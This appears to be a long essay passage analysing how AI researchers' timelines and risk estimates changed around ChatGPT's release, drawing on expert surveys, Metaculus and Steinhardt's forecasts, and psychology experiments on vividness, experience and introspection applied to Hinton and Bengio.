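| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if such machines exist, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
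| People who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for AI doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. The 2047 figure is unreliable because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The gap between the forecasts for every task and every job is even stranger, since a job is largely a collection of tasks. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the answers requires several judgment calls.

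The change between the two surveys is more trustworthy than either date because Grace's team used the same wording both times. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected these machines within 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

Predictions about particular tasks moved less. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year, which is notable for tasks that people mostly expected within a decade. But AI hadn't always progressed faster than expected. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and researchers now expected 15 of them later than before.

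### The risk estimate that stayed put

Respondents estimated the chance of extremely bad outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. The median answer was 5% both before and after ChatGPT. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

This is what one would expect if researchers learned much more about capability than about danger from the events of 2023. Even so, the earlier date made the same risk more pressing. In 2022 a typical researcher might have put the risk at 50% × 5% = 2.5% by 2060. A year later the same calculation gave 2.5% by 2047, when many more of the respondents would still be alive.

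The median can stay the same even when some opinions change, because it moves only when people near the middle change their answers, and many people asked for a small probability pick 5% or 10%. The question that named extinction directly had only 149 answers in 2022. Its mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, but with so few answers the true change could have been between a fall of about three points and a rise of about four. The surveys rule out a widespread shift to Hinton's level of alarm, but not a modest increase in concern.

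The 5% may not mean much. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of some very unlikely events. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that worried volunteers can't have produced the number, because people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also suggests that many people say 5% when they have no firm opinion.

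The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and by only two points in the following year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, 55% of respondents still thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, down from 59% a year earlier.

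### What the surveys can't show about individuals

Grace's team drew a new sample each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. It can show that average opinion changed, but not which researchers changed their minds. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 5% in 2022. If a year later 20 of them had changed their minds much as Hinton did and said 50%, while another 20 had dismissed the risk and said zero, the median would still be 5%.

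The average forecast can also change because the mix of respondents changes. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than other respondents. If their share of the sample had risen from 30% to 50%, the average would have moved roughly two years earlier, which is too little to explain a 13-year shift. Respondents from the two original conferences also gave much the same answers as the full 2023 sample. Everyone in the survey had published in 2022, so ChatGPT had not brought in an influx of newcomers.

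To see how individuals' forecasts changed, researchers have to survey the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019 with a small group who had taken the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The best evidence about individuals therefore predates GPT-3 and weakly suggests that their timelines lengthened. AI Impacts also recontacted earlier participants in 2022, but its report on that year's survey gives no separate results for them. It ran a fourth survey in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon".

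Even if the same researchers had all answered both surveys, their answers wouldn't isolate the effect of using a chatbot. Between the surveys, researchers could try ChatGPT, read GPT-4's exam results, see Hinton on television and sign two open letters, and nobody asked them which of these had changed their minds.

### Language researchers in the spring of 2022

The people closest to the technology were already divided before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 specialists in natural language processing, surveyed in May and June 2022. All had recently published at least two papers in the field, and they made up about 5% of those who qualified. Two of the researchers behind the survey, Julian Michael and Sam Bowman, later appeared in Quanta's oral history.

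In this group, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward artificial general intelligence, and 51% thought that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. About half of these specialists therefore already accepted in principle what PaLM's explanations of jokes persuaded Hinton of, though each respondent had to decide what "understand" meant.

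Of the respondents, 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have agreed with a milder wording. "Plausible" is a weak word, so this result is compatible with a typical probability estimate of 5%. Still, fear of catastrophe clearly existed before 2023.

These researchers were much less convinced that bigger models would be enough. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest misjudgment in the survey. Many other researchers thus shared Bengio's view that language models lacked something essential. The misjudgment may have made it easier to dismiss scaling as a fashion that other people had fallen for.

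The respondents were disproportionately American, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. Only 31% of European respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 61% of Americans, so a different mix of countries would have changed the result considerably.

### Forecasts of test scores

Survey predictions about the distant future can't be checked for decades. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts he could check within a year. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach by 30 June 2022 on four tests, including a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH and the 57-subject test that OpenAI later gave to GPT-4.

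The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On the 57-subject test they expected 57.1%, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because the top score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on the last day of the forecast period. But Steinhardt had also paid a group of forecasters with a strong track record to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they saw only about a 25% chance of it reaching 50% even by then.

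One of the four tests measured how well image-recognition programs could identify pictures altered to fool them. Forecasters expected the best program to score 70.4%, but it scored 66.6%. Steinhardt found it worrying that reliability was improving more slowly than expected while abilities were improving faster. Unlike most test scores, this one has some bearing on the conditional risk.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year, with his reasons. He reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the 57-subject test, which was higher than he had expected, but he had given a score at least that high about a one in three chance. The new record on MATH, 69.6%, was slightly below his middle estimate. The crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus were about as accurate as his. So four months before ChatGPT's release, people who worked from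 published results had predicted GPT-4's performance on a broad test reasonably well. By the formula in the section on probability, its score should have changed their views little.

Hypermind's forecasters had the same information, but their middle estimate for the 57-subject test was still only 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published advances should already give about 74%. GPT-4's score was far above the range they considered likely.

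He also noticed that experts did better when they wrote down numbers. In 2022 he had thought they were even worse than the forecasters, but he had based that on hallway conversations. When experts made formal predictions with a little money at stake, they did fairly well. Hinton's and Bengio's old timelines were more like the hallway remarks.

### When Metaculus moved

Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who makes one and updates continuously, so it gives a better idea of when opinion moved. One of its questions asks when the public will learn of a "weakly general" AI. According to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), this means a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test, score well on a college admission exam and play video games. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), by the same blogger, records the answer at intervals. The last row comes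 from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023).

| Date of reading | What had just happened | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2022 | Google had announced PaLM two weeks earlier | November 2032, then June 2032 the same afternoon |
| 19 June 2022 | | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | Google had just announced Minerva | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | OpenAI had released ChatGPT nine days earlier | October 2027 |
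| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten days earlier | A little over two years away |

The predicted date moved by about seven and a half years in all, roughly half of that by July 2022. The blogger thought ChatGPT had moved it "not by much", but he couldn't have known because he took no readings between July and December. The date then moved by more than two years between December and March, when people could both use the new models and read GPT-4's exam results.

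Forecasts on a stricter question, about AI with broader abilities, shifted even more clearly before ChatGPT. The predicted date moved later, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. By 12 April 2022, before anyone outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT, it had come forward 11 years to 2036. Leong (2022), who recorded that date at the time in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, attributed the latest drop to recent papers. Over the next year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date came forward about three more years, to about 2033.

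The forecast date clearly moved earlier, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain. Readers of Leong's earlier post pointed out that the number of people forecasting on the question had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, so some of the shift may reflect alarmed newcomers rather than existing forecasters changing their minds. The records also conflict. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which appeared after GPT-4, gives mid-2057 as the forecast from a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Leong's 2036.

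With that caution, the Metaculus forecasts are good evidence that someone could shorten their timeline on published results alone. The encounters may still have added something for everyone else. One commenter on Leong's 2023 post argued that, before the release, news of a coming general AI had the same breathless tone as promotions for cryptocurrency scams. He recalled that IBM's Watson had also sounded impressive and then disappointed people, and wrote that "direct access is the only way to know the difference". That is sensible for someone who can't tell good research from publicity, but Hinton and Bengio could tell them apart.

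### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments in persuasion

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

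The AI experts predicted test scores better than the superforecasters did. Around July 2022, when Minerva reached 50% on MATH, the superforecasters were about 95% sure that no model would score above 55% in 2024. A model passed that mark by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but Steinhardt still judged the experts' forecasts better.

The experts had shown that they knew more about how fast models were improving, so their timelines deserve more weight. But forecasting a mathematics score doesn't test anyone's judgment of whether capable machines would cause human extinction. The experts' forecasts may also have relied partly on inside knowledge. One participant later said that he had known GPT-4's score on the 57-subject test many months before the public did, so he had stayed out of that question.

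In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger and had them work through their differences for weeks. Neither group moved far toward the other. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the skeptics put it at about 0.1%.

By then anyone could try GPT-4, and the skeptics had spent weeks with people who knew the arguments for concern well. If the skeptics had simply lacked those arguments, or the experience that alarmed Hinton and Bengio, the disagreement should have narrowed. It persisted, so it probably came from deeper assumptions, such as how much to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened.

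### The 2023 timelines in late 2026

It is too early to judge Hinton's and Bengio's 2023 forecasts. Hinton estimated 20 years or less and wouldn't rule out five, which would be March 2028. Bengio's 90% range was five to 20 years, which begins in August 2028.

Other forecasters have moved toward the early end of those ranges, and some have moved past it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its estimates every few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for programming. The group's timelines became slightly shorter again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

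The large change came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In Grace's survey three years earlier, respondents had given an average chance of 10% that machines could do every task by 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

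If the AI Futures Project turns out to be right, Bengio's 2023 forecast was too cautious. A 90% range usually leaves 5% at each end, so his implied only about a 5% chance of human-level AI before August 2028.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than the more cautious forecasters expected. In 2023 Grace's respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of this by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven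 problems (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the work, so the AI didn't quite solve the problem unaided, but the proof still came far earlier than the 2023 respondents expected.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan interpret the same period differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks.

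Neither the Riemann proof nor MATH scores can decide between the two views, because a computer can check the results in both cases. Progress on open-ended work would be better evidence, as would signs that AI was speeding up research. The AI Futures Project made its November revision mainly because it estimated that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Grace's respondents may have had something like Kapoor's distinction in mind when they predicted that every job would be automated about 70 years after every task. They were asked to ignore how quickly people would adopt the machines, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some didn't.

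### Being right for a good reason

Bengio forecast in 2023 that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years. If it arrives in 2030, he will have been right, but so will anyone who guessed the same range. A correct forecast is evidence of good reasoning only to the extent that bad reasoning would probably have given a different answer. In 2023 a person could reach that range by extending published trends, by being dazzled by a conversation with a chatbot or by copying Hinton, so a correct forecast wouldn't show which of these Bengio did.

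Steinhardt's review of his own forecasts is a better test of reasoning because he checked whether scores had risen for the reasons he gave. On the 57-subject test, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models. On MATH, his forecast was good, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, a mistake he would have missed by checking only the score.

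Hinton and Bengio gave fewer reasons that anyone can check in this way. The best is Bengio's claim that the missing ingredients of deliberate reasoning might be close. Models have since become much better at reasoning, which supports the claim but doesn't show that his laboratory's approach was responsible. Hinton inferred a superior form of intelligence from a joke, without predicting any intermediate result that others could look for.

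### Whether the shortening was predictable

Timelines that shorten year after year seem to violate Carlsmith's rule that people shouldn't be able to predict which way their average estimate will move.

Predicted dates for human-level AI should usually get later in a year without surprising progress. A forecaster who always sees a 5% chance that it will arrive in the next 12 months has a median date about 13 and a half years away, and each year that passes without it makes that date a year later. Her date will keep getting earlier only if results keep being better than she expected.

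Metaculus seems to do fairly well by this standard. Its stricter date moved 15 years further into the future between August 2020 and October 2021, then moved closer when new papers appeared. The AI Futures Project's three updates in 2026 all went in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would match one time in four, so this is hardly proof of bad reasoning. Sentinel's revision doesn't add much to the suspicion, because its forecasters were reacting to much of the same news.

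The warning fits the researchers in Grace's survey better. Their average date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while GPT-4 scored about as well on a broad test as Steinhardt had thought it might. Some must have learned other things that justified a change. But a shift that large suggests that many hadn't taken in what was already public in the summer of 2022 until ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the commotion around them made them do so.

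Forecasters can also overcorrect by following the trend in other people's opinions too far. In March 2023 a reader of Leong's post fitted a straight line to the Metaculus dates for general AI and found that they were moving 5.5 years earlier each year. At that rate, the predicted date would meet the present in October 2025. When he used only the predictions made since the start of 2022, he got October 31, 2023, seven months after GPT-4. In 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, the Metaculus date was 2031.

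## Experiments on vivid information, direct experience and self-explanation

AI researchers shortened their timelines in 2023 by more than the new test scores alone seem to justify, possibly because using a chatbot changed their views more than its answers warranted. Psychologists have studied similar effects since the 1970s, mostly in students making everyday judgments. They have struggled, surprisingly, to show that vivid information reliably sways people more than dry facts, but have more easily shown that people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

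### Stories against statistics

In some of the early work, Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida at the University of Michigan told students about an experiment in which surprisingly few people had helped a stranger in distress. The students' expectations of other people hardly changed. But when students learned about two particular people who seemed nice but hadn't helped, they concluded that helping must be harder than they had thought.

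In a study Borgida and Nisbett published in 1977, some students read average ratings from everyone who had taken each course, while others heard a few students comment on the courses in person. The comments strongly influenced which courses they chose, and the averages had little effect, even though they summed up many more opinions. Relying on the comments wasn't necessarily irrational, because a comment can include information that an average rating doesn't, such as why someone liked the course. Hinton and Bengio may have got the same benefit from asking a chatbot their own questions.

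A later experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett found an error that is harder to excuse. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they gave people a story about a woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was atypical. The story influenced both groups' opinions of welfare recipients in general, though those who were told she was atypical should have learned very little from it. Someone who read PaLM's published joke explanations, knowing that Google had chosen them, could have made a similar mistake.

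Other researchers often failed to find that vividness persuades, even though these experiments made it seem obvious. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Nisbett also had trouble finding it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an unpublished study in which 60 students guessed how people had behaved, on average, in several experiments. Some students first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done, and some of those also watched a short video interview with that person. The researchers expected the video to pull the students' guesses toward that person's behavior, but found only weak support for this.

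Vividness can even make a message less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard an editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) accepted that vividness often makes no difference and can help or hurt. They proposed that its effect depends on which thoughts it brings to mind and whether they are favorable.

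The largest later analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), is more positive. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, comparing plainer messages with vivid ones that used such things as photographs, concrete words or personal testimony. On average, vivid messages shifted attitudes toward the message's position by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. This means a random person who got the vivid message would have a more favorable attitude than a random person who got the plainer one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

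The true effect is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed studies with extreme results, the effect on attitudes fell by almost half, to 0.17, which lowers the 59% to 55%. They still described the findings as unchanged. They also had to leave out studies that reported no significant effect without giving the averages, which probably inflated the estimate.

Personal testimony seemed to affect intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, though only five experiments measured this. A 2015 meta-analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that stories changed people's intentions more than statistics did, while statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes. So an encounter with a chatbot may be better at making people act on a belief than at giving them a new one. Bengio, who said he had understood Russell's warning only intellectually, might be an example.

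None of these experiments closely matches talking to a chatbot. The vivid messages argued for something, such as buying a product or getting a medical test, so researchers knew which way to expect people's views to shift. PaLM's explanation of a pun about whales contained no argument that AI was dangerous. Vividness might make someone more impressed by the program, but without a reason to fear an impressive program, they might be delighted instead.

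### Learning the odds by trying

People who use a chatbot also get a rough idea of how often it succeeds or misbehaves. Psychologists call this learning about a risk from experience, as opposed to learning from description, which means reading the probabilities. People can make very different choices depending on how they learned about the risk.

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from one of the gambles. They could press as often as they liked before choosing a gamble for real money.

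In one problem, the students had to choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. On average the gamble costs

0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points,

so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Of those who learned by pressing buttons, 72% did.

The main reason was that they hadn't pressed the buttons very often. Across the six problems, the typical student drew about 15 outcomes, roughly seven from each gamble. The chance of drawing seven times from the risky gamble without ever seeing the big loss is

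0.9^7 ≈ 48%.

Twelve students saw the loss less often than its probability would suggest, and all of them took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least that often, only six did. Hertwig and colleagues found that the students with buttons also tended to neglect rare gains.

Recent draws also influenced the students more than earlier ones. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted 59%. So even a person who has seen a rare event may give it too little weight if it happened a while ago. Critics suggested that the small samples could explain the whole gap, in which case the students were reasoning sensibly about the outcomes they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people neglect rare events for other reasons too.

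When a harm is rare, direct experience usually makes people too calm about it, which counts against the view that experience made Hinton and Bengio exaggerate the danger. If a chatbot does something alarming in one conversation out of 1,000, a person who has 100 conversations with it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing this happen. People also can't gain experience of an AI catastrophe by using a chatbot that hasn't caused one.

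Experience could still have made researchers overestimate what chatbots can do. A student who sees a 10% event twice in seven draws will think it more common than it is, and a researcher who gets two brilliant answers in an afternoon may make the same mistake. This would shorten the researcher's timeline but leave their estimate of the conditional risk unchanged or even lower. Grace's surveys found this kind of pattern, though they can't show that experience caused it.

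### The comparison with climate change

Elke Weber, one of the researchers on the gambling study, used the same distinction to explain why many people weren't alarmed by climate change. In a 2006 article she argued that people worry about dangers that provoke a gut reaction, which comes largely from experience. Few people had suffered from global warming themselves. Most had learned about it from scientists' averages and projections, so they could accept the science without feeling afraid.

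AI risk before 2023 was similar in some ways, and Carlsmith's gut feelings also lagged behind his beliefs. But a heat wave or flood is an example of the harm that climate scientists warn about, whereas a clever answer from GPT-4 isn't an example of AI harming anyone. It is more like a measurement of rising carbon dioxide, because it suggests that one of the conditions for harm is closer to being met.

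People who report experiencing global warming are also more likely to believe in it, but it isn't obvious which causes the other. Someone who believes in it may blame it for a hot summer that a skeptic would call ordinary weather. To find out, Teresa Myers and colleagues used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 2008 and 2011. They found that each influenced the other. Experience changed beliefs mainly among people who had not been very interested in the issue. Among those who were already deeply engaged, prior beliefs mainly shaped what they thought they had experienced.

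If the same is true of AI, specialists should be more likely than the public to see what they expect in a chatbot. Hofstadter's 2022 essay fits this fairly well, because he thought GPT-3 was empty and took its silly answers as proof. Bengio's experience fits it badly, because he went looking for ChatGPT's failures and came away impressed, though his prior belief may have delayed his change of mind by a month or two.

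### Mistaken explanations

People who change their minds can usually say why, and their explanations may sound convincing even when wrong. Nisbett and Wilson collected many examples of this. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

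People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, the researchers cut a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Students who read the shorter version found it just as moving. But 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's emotional impact.

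This might also help explain why people believe so firmly that vivid information is persuasive. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. A person asked what changed their mind may therefore pick the most striking thing they remember, whether or not it was the cause. Hinton's story about the joke could be an example.

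An experiment from 1931 shows how easily people can miss the real cause. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds.

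Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help as a hint. When he gave some people this hint before the useful one, all of them said the useless one had helped and denied that the other had played any part.

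Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these situations explain their reactions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inward. If so, someone who never had the experience should be able to guess their explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants judged her in four ways and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed what influence such details would have.

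The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses | Participants' explanations and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| How likable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
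| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Both the participants and the outsiders correctly identified what had influenced the participants' judgment of her intelligence, because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments, the participants' explanations were no guide to what had influenced them, but they still resembled the outsiders' guesses.

### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

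These studies don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson, as they admit, chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They also admit that most of the things they expected to have an effect on people had none, and that many they expected to have none did. The two specialists in human judgment were thus no better at predicting what would influence their participants than the participants were at explaining it afterward.

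Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the participants knew something about their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of self-report, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarized the subject had become. In 1989, Edward Russo and colleagues tested both thinking aloud and explaining afterward, and found that the later accounts contained substantial forgetting or invention in every task. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson had conceded by 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

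The best recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent. The researchers used computer models to infer from the choices how each person had made them, then compared this with the person's own description. The descriptions were often accurate, and more accurate than those of well-informed outsiders, so people weren't simply guessing what anyone in their position would do.

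A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that many people have misunderstood the stocking study. The shoppers failed to identify what caused their decision process, but introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and preferred the last pair, without knowing that its position influenced her. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help establish whether a chatbot caused Hinton's change of mind.

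### How far to trust Hinton and Bengio

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what influenced them when the true cause was both noticeable and plausible. A program that unexpectedly explains a joke is both, so Hinton may well be right that it influenced him. But his statement adds less evidence than it seems to, because an outsider who knew only that an AI scientist had used a chatbot and then become worried would also guess that the chatbot was responsible.

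Hinton's remark that he became frightened while working on analog computers is more informative in this respect. Few outsiders would have guessed it, so he probably didn't get it from a common theory about why people worry about AI. That doesn't prove the remark is true, since nobody would have guessed the professor's account of the monkeys either. But Hinton was working on analog computers at the time, and the problem he was trying to solve leads naturally to the copying argument.

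Less noticeable influences, such as worried colleagues, the race between Microsoft and Google, and the freedom of approaching retirement, might each have affected Hinton and Bengio more than they realized. Both men mention some of these, but neither is in a good position to judge how much each one mattered. In the study with the video interviews, students said they had made moderate use of what they knew about one person, whether that information had influenced their guesses heavily or not at all.

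People can also misremember what they used to think. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students what they thought of busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students in discussion groups with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average, having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had warned that they would check.

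Hinton and Bengio don't seem to have made this mistake about their timelines. They remember changing their minds, and Bengio's 2019 interview confirms his old view. If they misremember in the same way as the students, they probably understate how much they changed. But this study should make us doubt memories like Hinton's later claim that explaining a joke had "always" been his criterion.

Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, which is another reason to prefer Bengio's 2023 essay to his later, simpler accounts.

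These doubts are more about how the researchers came to their beliefs than about the case for those beliefs. Even if Hinton is wrong about what first convinced him that digital networks learn better than brains, the copying argument is as strong or weak as before. The doubts matter more when someone treats his change of mind as evidence in itself, reasoning that a chatbot must be remarkable if it alarmed Hinton.

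### Whether experts react differently

Most people in these experiments were students judging things they knew little about, and students made up the sample in 81% of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola analyzed. An expert has more facts to weigh against a vivid example and often knows how unusual it is. Nisbett and his colleagues later found that ordinary people use statistical reasoning on some kinds of problem, so even students can sometimes resist a vivid example.

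A medical example suggests how experience affects experts. Hertwig and colleagues describe parents who read that a childhood vaccine causes high fever in up to one child in 1,000 and seizures in about one in 14,000. A doctor has access to the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and rarely seen either reaction. If people give rare events more weight when they read about them than when they rely on experience, the parents will worry more than the doctor, though both have accurate information.

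They also cite a study in which doctors correctly took account of how common diseases had been in their own practice, but didn't do so when given the same kind of information as numbers. This suggests that experts can learn well from experience, perhaps better than from published tables. But a doctor sees thousands of patients and often finds out whether a diagnosis was right. In early 2023, Hinton and Bengio had been using the new chatbots for a few months. They could find out at once whether an answer was good, so their judgment of what the programs could do could improve with practice. They got no such feedback about whether more capable machines would escape control.

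Expertise also doesn't give people special insight into their own minds. The man who explained his solution with monkeys was a psychology professor. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks makes him a better judge of PaLM than most people, but it doesn't necessarily help him know why PaLM impressed him.

Surveys comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can't easily show what using one does to their opinions, because those who distrust AI may avoid it in the first place. An experiment could do better by assigning AI researchers at random to three groups before the release of a new model:

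1. The first group puts 20 questions of its own choosing to the model.
2. Each person in the second group reads the questions and answers of someone in the first, and knows that nobody has selected them.
3. The third group sees only the model's scores on standard tests, which the other two groups also receive.

Participants all give a timeline and a conditional risk before and after. If the average probability they give to human-level AI within 20 years rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, 10 in the second and four in the third, seeing the particular answers would have added six points to the effect of seeing the scores alone. Asking the questions oneself would have added another five, even though the second group saw the same answers.

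Some of those five points could still be reasonable, since the person who thinks up a question knows best what a good answer would prove. But if the first group also raised its estimate of conditional risk much more than the second, after the same friendly replies about jokes and paint, the difference would be hard to explain by any evidence about danger in the replies.
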